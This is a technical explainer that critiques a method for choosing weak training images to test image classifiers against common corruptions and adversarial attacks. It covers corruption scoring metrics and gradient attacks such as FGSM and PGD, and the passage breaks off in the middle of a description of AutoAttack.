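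Ngnawé and colleagues tested 32 networks on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test images and estimated each image's input margin with an attack that searches for the smallest successful change. Kendall's rank correlation between input margin and logit margin, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the networks. For these 30, an image vulnerable at a budget of 8/255 had a smaller logit margin than a safe one in 93% to 98% of random pairs. The other two networks had correlations of 0.28 and 0.43, which the researchers raised to 0.57 and 0.62 by training a small extra network to estimate the input margin from the features.

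Nuhu and colleagues cite these results in support of weak samples, but the evidence is indirect. All 32 networks were trained on attacked images, a method called *adversarial training*, whereas Nuhu and colleagues rank images for standard networks. Ngnawé and colleagues caution that input margins may mean little for a network that an attack can fool on every image. The input margin also measures the worst case, whereas random noise tests the average case. Suppose two images are equally far from the nearest boundary, but the first has wrong labels in many directions and the second in only one narrow direction. Random noise will often change the network's label for the first image and almost never for the second.

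Ngnawé and colleagues measured margin consistency on test images, so it remains open whether the logit margin ranks training images equally well. They warn that margin consistency may be lost when training continues long after the network gets every training image right. The features of the images in each class then draw together around the class average, an effect known as *neural collapse*.

### Does a large margin mean a stable image?

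Two papers from October 2026 disagree on how much a developer can learn by perturbing an image instead of just reading its margin. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, start from a simple inequality. Let $\Delta$ be the list of changes in the scores when someone perturbs the image. The label can flip only if some rival label makes up the whole margin, so

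$$d_{out}(x) \le |\Delta_{\text{winner}}| + |\Delta_{\text{rival}}| \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2.$$

An image therefore flips only if its margin is small or its scores change a lot. If a perturbation changes the scores of all images by similar amounts, mostly the images with small margins will flip, and making 50 neighbours adds little information beyond the margins.

Kalita and Singh applied six mild changes to each image, including rotation, noise and blur. Among images with similar margins, the size of the change in the scores was almost useless for telling right predictions from wrong ones. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong prediction, choosing by this size identified the wrong one 51.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But they were testing whether instability reveals errors on *unaltered* images, whereas a robustness test is meant to find correct predictions that become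 wrong when the image is corrupted. The inequality applies to both questions, but the experimental result applies only to the first.

They also use the inequality to find images that are unlikely to flip. For each calibration image, they take the largest value of $\sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2$ across the changes, then find the level that about 95% of these values stay below. For a new image from the same source, the chance that its margin exceeds this level and one of the changes still flips it is at most 5%. The 5% limit held in all 84 runs. A developer could use this to skip the most stable training images and make neighbours only for the others.

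Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, argue that margins miss unstable images. They prove that a classifier can have as large a margin as one likes at some image while its scores change arbitrarily fast nearby. The proof shows that such images are possible but doesn't show that they are common. Their own ranking makes one altered copy $\tilde{x}$ of each image, for example by flipping or cropping it, and computes

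$$\frac{\|f(x)-f(\tilde{x})\|_2}{\|x-\tilde{x}\|_2+\eta},$$

where $f$ gives the scores and $\eta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They attack only the 20–30% of images in each training batch with the highest values, and report robust accuracy comparable to or better than that of other methods, in less training time. This is a useful result for training, but it isn't a direct test of whether the top-ranked images are the ones that flip. An image whose scores change fast may still keep its label if its margin is large enough.

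Experiments by Zhong and colleagues give some support to Asante and colleagues. Zhong's group used low confidence to flag weak images, and for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, 86% of the flagged images were indeed weak. But this method found only about a quarter of the weak images, because the network was confident about many images whose neighbours it mislabelled. A higher confidence cut-off would have caught more of them, so the comparison slightly understates how well confidence works.

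Ranking images by their number of wrong neighbours accounts for both the margin and the change in the scores, so it is the safest of these rankings for the perturbation that produced the neighbours, but the developer still has to choose that perturbation. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) criticises average-case estimates for assuming a fixed distribution of perturbations, and instead searches for the distribution under which the network performs worst.

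*OTI* (2026) criticises existing measures of how easily an attack can alter an image's label, such as the smallest change that fools a stand-in network, because they all need a model, and it proposes one that doesn't. Ranking images this way would give every network the same test images, which makes comparisons between networks fairer. It could work if weakness depends mostly on the image. On CIFAR-10, Zhong and colleagues found that neighbour accuracy differed by less than 0.2 between any two of their networks for 60% of the images, so weakness seems to depend on both the image and the network.

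### How selection can distort the error profile

Picking images for their sensitivity to random noise can make noise look like the network's worst weakness when it isn't. Suppose a network misclassifies 20% of its training images under noise and 30% under fog, and that failing under one doesn't change an image's chance of failing under the other. A developer who tests only the images that fail under noise will measure an error rate of 100% for noise and 30% for fog. The developer would then retrain the network on noise, even though fog causes more errors across the full training set.

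The distortion is smaller if the same images are fragile under every type of corruption. Images with small margins should be fragile under many types, so selecting them would raise all the errors together. Selecting images whose scores react strongly to noise in particular would mainly raise the noise errors. Kalita and Singh found some sign of such a specific effect. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, stability under perturbation detected errors better than the margin did, but this advantage did not carry over to unseen kinds of shift.

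The results of Nuhu and colleagues suggest that much of the weakness is shared. The AllConvNet did worse on the selected images than on test images under every corruption except brightness, including frost and others that look nothing like noise. For Gaussian noise its error was 76% on the selected images, and Nuhu and colleagues mention about 65% for corrupted test images. If that figure is right, noise was already a serious weakness before any selection. (It needs some caution, because the same sentence gives an error of about 80% for an attack that their results table puts at 44%.)

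The selection is also stricter for some datasets than for others. Nuhu and colleagues take 10,000 of 50,000 images (one in five) for CIFAR, but 5,000 of about 120,000 (one in 24) for ImageNet-100. The ImageNet-100 images are therefore a much more extreme group, and errors on them aren't comparable with errors on the CIFAR images. If a network mislabels even 5% of its clean ImageNet-100 training images, those alone could fill the selection.

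Another drawback of a fixed number is that even a very robust network will have 10,000 "weak" samples. With a cut-off, such as a neighbour accuracy of 0.75, the number of weak samples would fall as the network became more robust, so it would also be a useful measure of robustness.

Errors on the weakest images are also a poor guide to errors on the whole training set. The AllConvNet misclassifies about 45% of the selected fifth under frost. If it does no worse on the other images, its error rate on all training images could be anywhere from 9% to 45%. Its error rate on test images is a little below 30%, which is within this range, so the comparison can't show whether the network handles frost better on images it was trained on.

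The missing control group, 10,000 random training images under the same corruptions and attacks, would separate these effects. Comparing the control group with the test images would show how much training on an image helps, if the tester first drops the images that the network mislabels when clean. Comparing the control group with the weak samples would show how much the selection raises the error for each perturbation type. If the selection raised noise errors far more than the others, the ranking of types would be suspect. For the common corruptions on CIFAR, the control group would take 750,000 runs of the network, less than a third of the number the ranking requires.

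## Scoring failures under common corruptions, type by type

After choosing the images, the developer corrupts them in known ways and counts the errors for each corruption. Comparing the counts is harder than collecting them, because researchers divide the counts by different baselines and give the resulting scores nearly identical names.

### The fifteen corruptions

Nuhu and colleagues take their corruptions from ImageNet-C, for which Hendrycks and Dietterich chose fifteen types in four groups:

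- Noise: Gaussian noise adds a random amount to every pixel value, as happens in low light. Shot noise arises because light arrives in separate particles. Impulse noise sets scattered pixel values to the minimum or maximum, as bit errors can.
- Blur: Defocus blur imitates a badly focused lens, and glass blur imitates frosted glass by shuffling nearby pixels. Motion blur comes from a moving camera, and zoom blur from a camera that approaches the object quickly.
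- Weather: Snow, frost and fog cover or veil the picture. Brightness lightens it, as stronger daylight would.
- Digital: This group contains reduced contrast, elastic transformation (which stretches or squeezes small regions), pixelation and JPEG compression.

The grouping matters because Nuhu and colleagues later pick the worst type from each group. Wang and colleagues count brightness as a digital corruption, but this doesn't affect which types Nuhu and colleagues pick, since brightness is never the worst type in either group.

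Each corruption type has five severities, so every image gets 75 altered copies. Where possible, the corruption also varies between images at the same severity. For example, each image gets its own fog cloud.

### How the code makes noise and low contrast

The software library yamle includes an adapted version of the original ImageNet-C code, with the settings for each severity. For Gaussian noise, the code scales the pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and computes

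$$x' = \text{clip}(x + n), \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2),$$

with a fresh random number $n$ for every pixel value. "Clip" means that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1. The severity sets the standard deviation $\sigma$.

For contrast, the code finds the average value $m$ of each colour across the image and pulls every pixel value towards it:

$$x' = \text{clip}\big(m + c\,(x - m)\big).$$

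Suppose the pixel values average 0.5 and run from 0.1 to 0.9. At the highest CIFAR severity, $c = 0.15$, which narrows the range to 0.44 to 0.56. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, the darkest and lightest pixels are then about 31 steps apart.

Lowering the contrast leaves nearly all the information in the picture, since stretching the values out again undoes most of the change and loses only what rounding removed. Subtracting noise requires knowing the random numbers that produced it. An error under low contrast is therefore harder to excuse than one under noise.

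The settings also depend on the size of the image:

| Setting | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise $\sigma$, CIFAR | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Gaussian noise $\sigma$, ImageNet | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Contrast $c$, CIFAR | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Contrast $c$, ImageNet | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| JPEG quality, CIFAR | 80 | 65 | 58 | 50 | 40 |
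| JPEG quality, ImageNet | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |

Severity 3 on CIFAR is a different test from severity 3 on ImageNet. The strongest CIFAR noise falls between the two mildest ImageNet levels, and the strongest CIFAR compression is milder than the mildest ImageNet compression. Milder settings make sense for CIFAR because its images have so few pixels.

A smaller difference between ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C is their file format. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C pictures as lightly compressed JPEG files, so every noisy image also has some compression damage. They stored CIFAR-10-C without JPEG compression, as *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) points out.

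### Equal severities are not equally severe

The five severity levels are also not matched across corruption types. In the yamle code for CIFAR, shot noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{x/k}$ for a pixel of value $x$, where $k$ falls from 500 at severity 1 to 50 at severity 5. For a mid-grey pixel ($x = 0.5$), that is 0.03 at severity 1, 0.07 at severity 3 and 0.10 at severity 5, compared with 0.04, 0.08 and 0.10 for Gaussian noise. Dark pixels get even less shot noise, but very bright ones get more. A network may therefore make fewer errors under shot noise than under Gaussian noise simply because the benchmark's shot noise is a little weaker.

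*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) measured such differences for another family of distortions, using photographs from the COCO collection. One of its measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which falls by 10 decibels whenever the mean squared change in pixel values grows tenfold. At severity 5, the ratio was 20.5 decibels for white noise and 10.2 for brightening, so the mean squared change was about ten times as large for brightening.

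Brightness can change pixel values a lot, yet it is the mildest of the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions for every network discussed below. Matching all types by the size of the pixel change would therefore not make them equally hard for people or for networks. An error profile reflects the chosen settings as well as the network's weaknesses. If a network has a 60% error rate under glass blur and 30% under fog, a developer can conclude only that it handles glass blur worse than fog at the settings tested.

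### Averaging over severities

Write $E_{s,c}$ for a network's error on images with corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The simplest summary of a type is the average over the five severities, which Nuhu and colleagues call the unnormalized corruption error:

$$\text{uCE}_c = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}.$$

Networks that behave quite differently can have the same average error. A network with an error of 20% at every severity averages 20%, and so does one that has an error of 10% at the first four severities but breaks down at the last, with 60%.

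The labels are also least trustworthy at severity 5. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that alter a vision model's internal representations, leaves this level out of its ImageNet-C tests because the corruption often obscures the object. On CIFAR-10, a network that guesses at random is wrong 90% of the time. If a corruption made the images unrecognizable at severity 5, that level alone could add 18 points to the average error across the five severities without showing any weakness in the network.

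Printing the error at each of the five severities, rather than only averages as Nuhu and colleagues do, would solve both problems. This takes little effort with CIFAR-10-C because each file stores its images in order of severity, with the first 10,000 at severity 1 and the last 10,000 at severity 5 (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P*).

### Dividing by AlexNet

Some corruptions are harder than others for any network. To allow for this, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, their baseline. The result is the Corruption Error:

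$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

The *mean corruption error*, or mCE, is the average of this quantity over the fifteen types. Hendrycks and Dietterich write it as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 by definition and a network that makes half as many errors under every corruption scores 50.

A network can score well on this measure simply because it makes few errors on clean images. The Relative Corruption Error therefore compares how much the errors *rise*:

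$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\big)}.$$

(Hendrycks and Dietterich print the formula without the inner brackets, which leaves it unclear whether to subtract the clean error once or five times. Wang and colleagues subtract it at every severity, and only this reading reproduces the published scores.)

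Hendrycks and Dietterich publish AlexNet's average error for each type, so the plain errors of the other networks are easy to recover. For ResNet-50, with a clean error of 23.9%, four of the types look like this:

| Corruption | AlexNet error | ResNet-50 error | CE | Relative CE | Corrupted error ÷ clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 70.9% | 80 | 104 | 2.97 |
| Elastic transformation | 64.6% | 54.9% | 85 | 146 | 2.30 |
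| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 46.7% | 77 | 132 | 1.96 |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 32.2% | 57 | 62 | 1.35 |

Under JPEG compression, ResNet-50 makes fewer errors than AlexNet, so its CE is below 100. But its error rises 22.8 points from the clean level, while AlexNet's rises only 17.2, so ResNet-50's Relative CE is well above 100. ResNet-50 is still the better choice of the two for compressed photographs, because it classifies more of them correctly.

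Dividing by AlexNet's error also changes which corruptions look worst. Of the fifteen, elastic transformation gives ResNet-50 its second-highest CE but only its twelfth-highest error. The high CE means ResNet-50 improves on AlexNet less under elastic transformation than under most other corruptions. CE is useful for tracking progress in the field, but a developer who wants to know where a network fails most often needs the plain error rates.

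### Dividing by the network's own clean error

Nuhu and colleagues use the ratio in the last column of that table. They divide the corrupted error by the same network's error on the clean *test* set:

$$\text{RCErr}_c = \frac{\text{uCE}_c}{E_{\text{clean}}}.$$

They call this the "relative corruption error" (RCErr), a name Hendrycks and Dietterich use for a different quantity. RCErr does not subtract the clean error or use AlexNet as a baseline. For ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise, RCErr is 2.97, while Hendrycks and Dietterich's older Relative Corruption Error is 104%, or 1.04.

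The term "mean corruption error" (mCE) has the same problem. Nuhu and colleagues use it for the plain average of the fifteen uCE values. ResNet-18's errors on ImageNet-C give an mCE of 84.7 by the original definition and about 67% by theirs. (The original paper allows any baseline, including an imaginary network that is always wrong, and dividing by that network's errors gives the plain average.) Readers have to check the definitions before comparing mCEs from different papers.

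Within a single network, RCErr ranks the corruptions exactly as the plain error does, because the divisor is the same for all of them. It can mislead when comparing networks, because a lower clean error makes the ratio larger, so a network can look more fragile just because it is more accurate on clean pictures. If retraining doubled a network's clean error and left its corrupted error unchanged, the ratio would halve even though the network had become worse.

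The ratio also has a maximum, since no error can exceed 100%. A network with a clean error of 6.1% can score at most 16.4, and one with a clean error of 25.1% at most 4.0. The ratios for CIFAR-10 are therefore much larger than those for CIFAR-100, but the difference is weak evidence about which task corruption affects more.

### Three networks on CIFAR-10-C1

For CIFAR-10-C1, the set of corrupted weak samples, Nuhu and colleagues print a ratio for each network and type. Multiplying it by the clean test error recovers the plain error. The AllConvNet's ratio under Gaussian noise is 12.52 and its clean error is 6.10%, so its error is 12.52 × 6.10% = 76.4%. The same calculation for the whole table gives the errors in brackets:

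| Corruption | AllConvNet | DenseNet | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 12.52 (76.4%) | 12.91 (74.9%) | 12.43 (64.6%) |
| Shot noise | 10.47 (63.9%) | 10.96 (63.6%) | 10.21 (53.1%) |
| Impulse noise | 9.71 (59.2%) | 9.50 (55.1%) | 8.44 (43.9%) |
| Glass blur | 10.29 (62.8%) | 10.74 (62.3%) | 10.77 (56.0%) |
| Zoom blur | 5.50 (33.6%) | 4.57 (26.5%) | 4.15 (21.6%) |
| Motion blur | 5.00 (30.5%) | 4.64 (26.9%) | 4.61 (24.0%) |
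| Defocus blur | 3.96 (24.2%) | 3.46 (20.1%) | 2.43 (12.6%) |
| Frost | 6.82 (41.6%) | 7.81 (45.3%) | 6.77 (35.2%) |
| Snow | 5.00 (30.5%) | 5.71 (33.1%) | 5.45 (28.3%) |
| Fog | 3.29 (20.1%) | 2.80 (16.2%) | 2.28 (11.9%) |
| Brightness | 0.465 (2.8%) | 0.412 (2.4%) | 0.276 (1.4%) |
| Contrast | 6.04 (36.8%) | 5.35 (31.0%) | 4.22 (21.9%) |
| Pixelation | 4.53 (27.6%) | 6.20 (36.0%) | 5.99 (31.1%) |
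| JPEG compression | 3.85 (23.5%) | 7.18 (41.6%) | 7.20 (37.4%) |
| Elastic transformation | 3.09 (18.8%) | 4.19 (24.3%) | 3.68 (19.1%) |

The AllConvNet and the WideResNet have nearly equal ratios under Gaussian noise (12.52 and 12.43), but the AllConvNet misclassifies almost 12 more images per hundred.

All three networks do worst under glass blur and the three kinds of noise. Some of the noise errors probably occur because the images were selected for instability under random noise. The networks seem to be weak to glass blur regardless of this selection, since glass blur looks nothing like random noise and also causes many errors on unselected images. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* reports that a larger WideResNet correctly labels only 51.1% of the ordinary CIFAR-10-C test images under glass blur, against 79.9% to 85.5% under defocus, motion and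 zoom blur.

The networks differ most on the digital corruptions. The AllConvNet has a higher error on low contrast (36.8%) than on JPEG compression (23.5%), while DenseNet and WideResNet have a higher error on JPEG compression. Averaged over all fifteen types, the AllConvNet and DenseNet have almost the same error, 36.8% and 37.3%. A developer who saw only these averages would miss that, of the two corruptions, DenseNet needs more improvement on JPEG compression and the AllConvNet on low contrast.

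Brightness is the only type with a ratio below 1, so the networks make fewer errors on the brightened images than on unaltered test images. This is possible because they trained on the originals of the brightened images but have never seen the test images. A ratio of 1 would normally mean that the corruption does no harm. Here, if a network labels the clean originals almost perfectly, their ratio is already near 0, so even a ratio of 0.465 could include some damage from the brightening. Dividing by the clean error on the selected images wouldn't help much, because that error may be close to zero, which would make the ratios enormous. Subtracting it would work better and would give the rise in error in percentage points.

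### Which types count as failures?

Nuhu and colleagues sort the corruptions into a "robust" group, where performance does not fall much, and a "non-robust" group, where it falls substantially. They don't say how large a fall has to be to count as substantial. In practice they mark the corruption with the highest ratio in each of the four categories. For the AllConvNet these are frost, contrast, glass blur and Gaussian noise. For DenseNet and WideResNet, JPEG compression replaces contrast.

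Taking the worst type from each category doesn't necessarily give the four worst types overall. The AllConvNet makes errors far more often under shot noise (63.9%) and impulse noise (59.2%) than under frost (41.6%) or contrast (36.8%), but the list leaves out both noises because Gaussian noise is worse. This makes sense if retraining on Gaussian noise also helps with the other two, since the list then covers more kinds of damage. Otherwise, the developer has ignored two of the network's largest weaknesses.

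Nuhu and colleagues describe an error below 30% as "typically considered acceptable in robustness-critical applications" and cite two works for this, one of them the ImageNet-C paper. Hendrycks and Dietterich set no such level in that paper, and 30% would be a strange choice. Nobody would accept a car that misread almost three in ten road signs in frosty weather. The tolerable error depends on the consequences of a mistake, so a developer has to set the limit for each application.

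### Impossible errors on CIFAR-100

The same three networks have much the same weaknesses on CIFAR-100-C1. As before, the AllConvNet's highest ratios are for frost, contrast, glass blur and Gaussian noise, and the other two networks' highest ratios are for the same corruptions, with JPEG compression in place of contrast.

However, the conversion to plain errors fails for two of the networks. DenseNet has a ratio of 3.761 under Gaussian noise and a published clean error of 28.6%, which gives an error of 107.6%. For WideResNet, 3.707 × 27.9% is 103.4%. An error can't exceed 100%, so in each case either the ratio or the clean error must be wrong. The size of these two networks' errors is therefore unknown, but if Nuhu and colleagues divided every entry in a row by the same wrong number, the order of the corruptions within that row is still correct.

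The AllConvNet's row at least gives possible values, from 11.0% under brightness to 90.0% under Gaussian noise.

### Two networks on ImageNet-100

For the larger photographs of ImageNet-100, Nuhu and colleagues compare ResNet-18 with Swin V2 B, a transformer (a newer design that relates distant parts of a picture to each other). Their clean errors are 18.54% and 7.20%. The highest ratio in each category is:

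| Category | ResNet-18 | Swin V2 B |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | snow, 3.635 (67.4%) | snow, 5.405 (38.9%) |
| Digital | contrast, 3.647 (67.6%) | contrast, 5.256 (37.8%) |
| Blur | defocus, 3.308 (61.3%) | glass, 5.332 (38.4%) |
| Noise | impulse, 4.088 (75.8%) | shot, 5.097 (36.7%) |

Swin has a much lower error than ResNet-18 in every row, but the ratio of corrupted to clean error ranks it as the weaker network each time. In snow, Swin's error rises from 7.2% to 38.9%, an increase of 31.7 points, while ResNet-18's rises from 18.5% to 67.4%, an increase of 48.9 points. Swin's ratio is still higher because its clean error is so small. ResNet-18 could not reach Swin's ratio of 5.405 even if it got every image wrong, because its ratio would then be 100 ÷ 18.54 = 5.39.

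The comparison also can't show that transformers in general are more robust to snow. Nuhu and colleagues adapted a Swin network already trained on other data, so the two networks differ in training as well as design.

For some models, the worst corruption type is hard to distinguish from the second worst. ResNet-18's ratio is 3.308 for defocus blur and 3.297 for glass blur, which corresponds to a difference of 0.2 percentage points in error. With 5,000 test images, sampling variation can easily produce a gap of that size. The worst type is mostly much clearer on CIFAR-10. The AllConvNet's error is 12 percentage points higher under Gaussian noise than under shot noise, although the weaker settings for shot noise probably account for some of that difference.

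The worst types differ from those on CIFAR, where frost caused more errors than snow and Gaussian noise more than impulse noise. This is expected, since the settings differ for the two image sizes. Hendrycks and Dietterich reported in the 2018 version of their paper that results on 32-by-32 images do not predict robustness on larger ones, so a developer who works with large photographs can't rely on CIFAR results to show which corruptions will cause the most errors.

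A more serious doubt is whether these rows are labeled correctly. Nuhu and colleagues label them ImageNet-100-C1, the corrupted *training* images. The fifteen errors average 56.9% for ResNet-18 and 30.1% for Swin. Elsewhere in their paper, the same networks have mean errors of 56.956% and 30.123% on ImageNet-100-C, the corrupted *test* images. Both pairs agree to within 0.05 points, whereas on CIFAR-10 the averages for corrupted training and test images differ by 3 to 8 points. It is hard to believe that a selection of the least stable training images would match the test images so closely for both networks.

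The brightness results support the same conclusion. The ratio is about 1.68 for both networks on ImageNet-100, compared with less than 0.5 on CIFAR, where the networks had learned the originals. The ImageNet-100 rows most likely come from test images mislabeled as training images. If so, they are a valid error profile of the usual kind, but they provide no evidence of how the method works with training images.

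### Corrupted training images against corrupted test images

Nuhu and colleagues present the AllConvNet's higher errors on CIFAR-10-C1 than on CIFAR-10-C as support for their method. (For frost, their text gives about 45% against less than 30%, but their table implies 41.6% for the first figure. The gap is large either way.) The averages over all fifteen types, calculated from their figures, show how the difference varies between networks:

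| Network and dataset | Weak training images | All test images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 36.8% | 31.6% | +5.2 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 37.3% | 29.1% | +8.2 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 30.8% | 27.5% | +3.4 |
| AllConvNet, CIFAR-100 | 52.8% | 56.7% | −3.9 |

Nuhu and colleagues conclude that weak samples magnify the effect of difficult corruptions. But the weak samples differ from the test images in two ways. They are familiar to the network, which lowers the error, and unusually unstable, which raises it. On CIFAR-10, the AllConvNet mislabels only 6.1% of clean test images, so replacing them with familiar images can't prevent many errors, and selecting unstable ones has the larger effect. On CIFAR-100, it mislabels 25.1%, so familiarity removes far more errors. This would explain why the weak training images are easier on average than the test images on that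 dataset. Nuhu and colleagues report the same trend as on CIFAR-10 for all networks and datasets, especially for the non-robust types. The trend may hold for those types, but it doesn't hold for the AllConvNet's average on CIFAR-100.

A higher error rate does not by itself make a test better. Raising the severity also produces more errors, without showing the developer which corruption to fix first. It would be more useful to know whether the weak samples rank the corruption types differently from the test images, and whether their ranking is a better guide, but the published averages are not enough to determine either.

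To separate the two effects, a developer could rank the test images by the same procedure and take the weakest fifth. On CIFAR that gives 2,000 images, enough to measure an error rate to within about two percentage points. The developer could then compare weak training images with equally weak test images under each corruption. If the corruption types fell in the same order of error on both sets, the developer could rely on the training images to find the network's worst corruptions and keep the test set for the final check.

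## Scoring failures under adversarial perturbations

Finding an adversarial perturbation requires a search that uses a classifier, so the measured error depends on the quality of the search as well as on the network. A poor search can make a fragile network look robust, and several of Nuhu and colleagues' adversarial results suggest that this happened in their tests.

### How a gradient attack works

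Training uses the *gradient* of the loss, a list of how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly, and moves the weights against it to lower the loss. An attack instead keeps the weights fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the pixel values, and changes those values to raise the loss for the correct label.

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

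$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\nabla_x L$ for its gradient with respect to the pixels. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each number. Every pixel value therefore moves by the full budget $\varepsilon$, upwards if that raises the loss and downwards if it doesn't.

A classifier might read only two pixel values and compute the score $2x_1 - x_2 + b$, where $b$ is a constant. It labels an image "frog" if the score is positive and "truck" if it is negative. In this example, a picture of a frog scores 0.05, and the budget lets each pixel value change by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. Lowering $x_1$ by 0.031 reduces the score by 0.063, and raising $x_2$ by 0.031 reduces it by another 0.031. The score falls to −0.044, and the label becomes "truck".

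A random change of the same size moves each pixel value up or down by 0.031. The four possible combinations change the score by +0.094, +0.031, −0.031 and −0.094. Only the last lowers the score by more than the margin of 0.05, so a random change flips the label in one case out of four.

Random changes become much less effective than an attack as the number of pixels grows. If a linear classifier has 3,072 weights, one for each value in a CIFAR image, and each weight is either 1 or −1, an attack that changes each value by 0.031 shifts the score by 3,072 × 0.031, or about 96, because all the changes push in the same direction. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by only about 1.7. A single FGSM step would flip the label of an image with a margin of 10, but a million random perturbations, each tried separately, would almost certainly fail to.

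Random testing is a poor substitute for an attack because it is unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an attack looks for one directly. Nuhu and colleagues use *untargeted* attacks, which count any wrong label as a success, partly because such attacks "are assumed to occur naturally". That reason is doubtful, since noise almost never lines up with a network's gradient by chance. The better reason to include attacks in a test is that they probe the worst case.

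For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the most damaging change that the budget allows, because the gradient is the same everywhere. In a neural network the gradient changes as the image changes, so a direction that was right at the start can be wrong halfway. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

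Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted changes. The projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel value outside the budget to the nearest permitted value. If a pixel starts at 100 on a 0 to 255 scale and the budget is 8, it may end anywhere from 92 to 108, so a step from 107 to 109 ends at 108.

PGD could get stuck at a point where no small step raises the loss, although a much higher loss is possible elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues checked this by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated points, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD. The experiment gives some reason to trust PGD on an ordinary network, though it isn't a proof.

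### Six attacks, mostly one test

Nuhu and colleagues use FGSM, PGD and four others:

- The basic iterative method (BIM) is PGD without a random starting point.
- R+FGSM first takes a random step, then follows the gradient.
- Momentum FGSM adds earlier gradients to the current one, so that a single unusual gradient doesn't throw the search off course.
- A universal perturbation is one fixed change that the attacker adds to every image.

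They generated their attacked test sets with the default settings of the software library torchattacks. In its current documentation, the first five attacks have a default budget of 8/255, and the multi-step ones among them default to ten steps with $\alpha$ = 2/255. Ten steps of this size let PGD move a pixel value across its whole permitted range, which is 16/255 wide.

R+FGSM uses $\alpha$ differently. In the *Torchattacks* (2020) formula, the random step has size $\alpha$ and each later step has size $\varepsilon - \alpha$. With the current defaults, each later step is 6/255, three times as large as PGD's, so it can easily overshoot.

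An error profile is less informative for these attacks than for corruptions. Fog and glass blur change a picture in different ways, so a network can be weak against one and strong against the other. FGSM, BIM, PGD, R+FGSM and momentum FGSM are different ways of searching the same set of changes. If PGD makes a network err on 90% of images and FGSM on 50%, FGSM missed many of the errors that PGD found, and the network has no special weakness to PGD. Only the universal perturbation is a substantially different test, because an attacker can prepare it in advance and add it to images not yet seen.

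Nuhu and colleagues meant to sort the attacks into "robust" and "non-robust" groups by the ratio of attacked to clean error, as they did for the corruptions. All six attacks in the adversarial half of the validation set fell in the non-robust group, so the paper omits the ratios. It also gives no adversarial errors for the weak training images. Nuhu and colleagues chose PGD for retraining because it improved the networks more than the other attacks did. That criterion is sensible but has little to do with the validation errors.

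A strong attack that changes each pixel value by at most 8/255 makes an undefended network misclassify nearly every image, whichever method finds the changes. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, lists a WideResNet with ordinary training that labels 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly and 0.0% of attacked ones.

### An attack only sets a minimum

The robust error is the share of images that the network gets wrong under at least one permitted change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al.), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, points out that computing this error exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method is fast enough in general. An attack that succeeds on 40% of images shows that the robust error is at least 40%, but a better attack might succeed on 90%.

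Some methods instead prove that no permitted change to an image can alter its predicted label. For one small five-layer network on the leaderboard, attacks show that the robust error is at least 67.36%, and a proof shows that it is at most 67.76%. The two bounds are usually much further apart, especially if the developers didn't train the network with such a proof in mind, so most researchers rely on attacks.

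An attack can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. Suppose someone multiplies all of a network's scores by 1,000. The predicted labels and the true robust error stay the same, but the confidence in the winning label is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the usual loss to zero. FGSM then leaves the image unchanged, so the tester measures the clean error and mistakes it for the robust error. Researchers call this *gradient masking*. It is worth checking for in a test on training images, because networks are usually most confident about those images.

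Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack in 2020 to make such mistakes less likely. It runs four attacks in sequence:

1. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses the ordinary loss.
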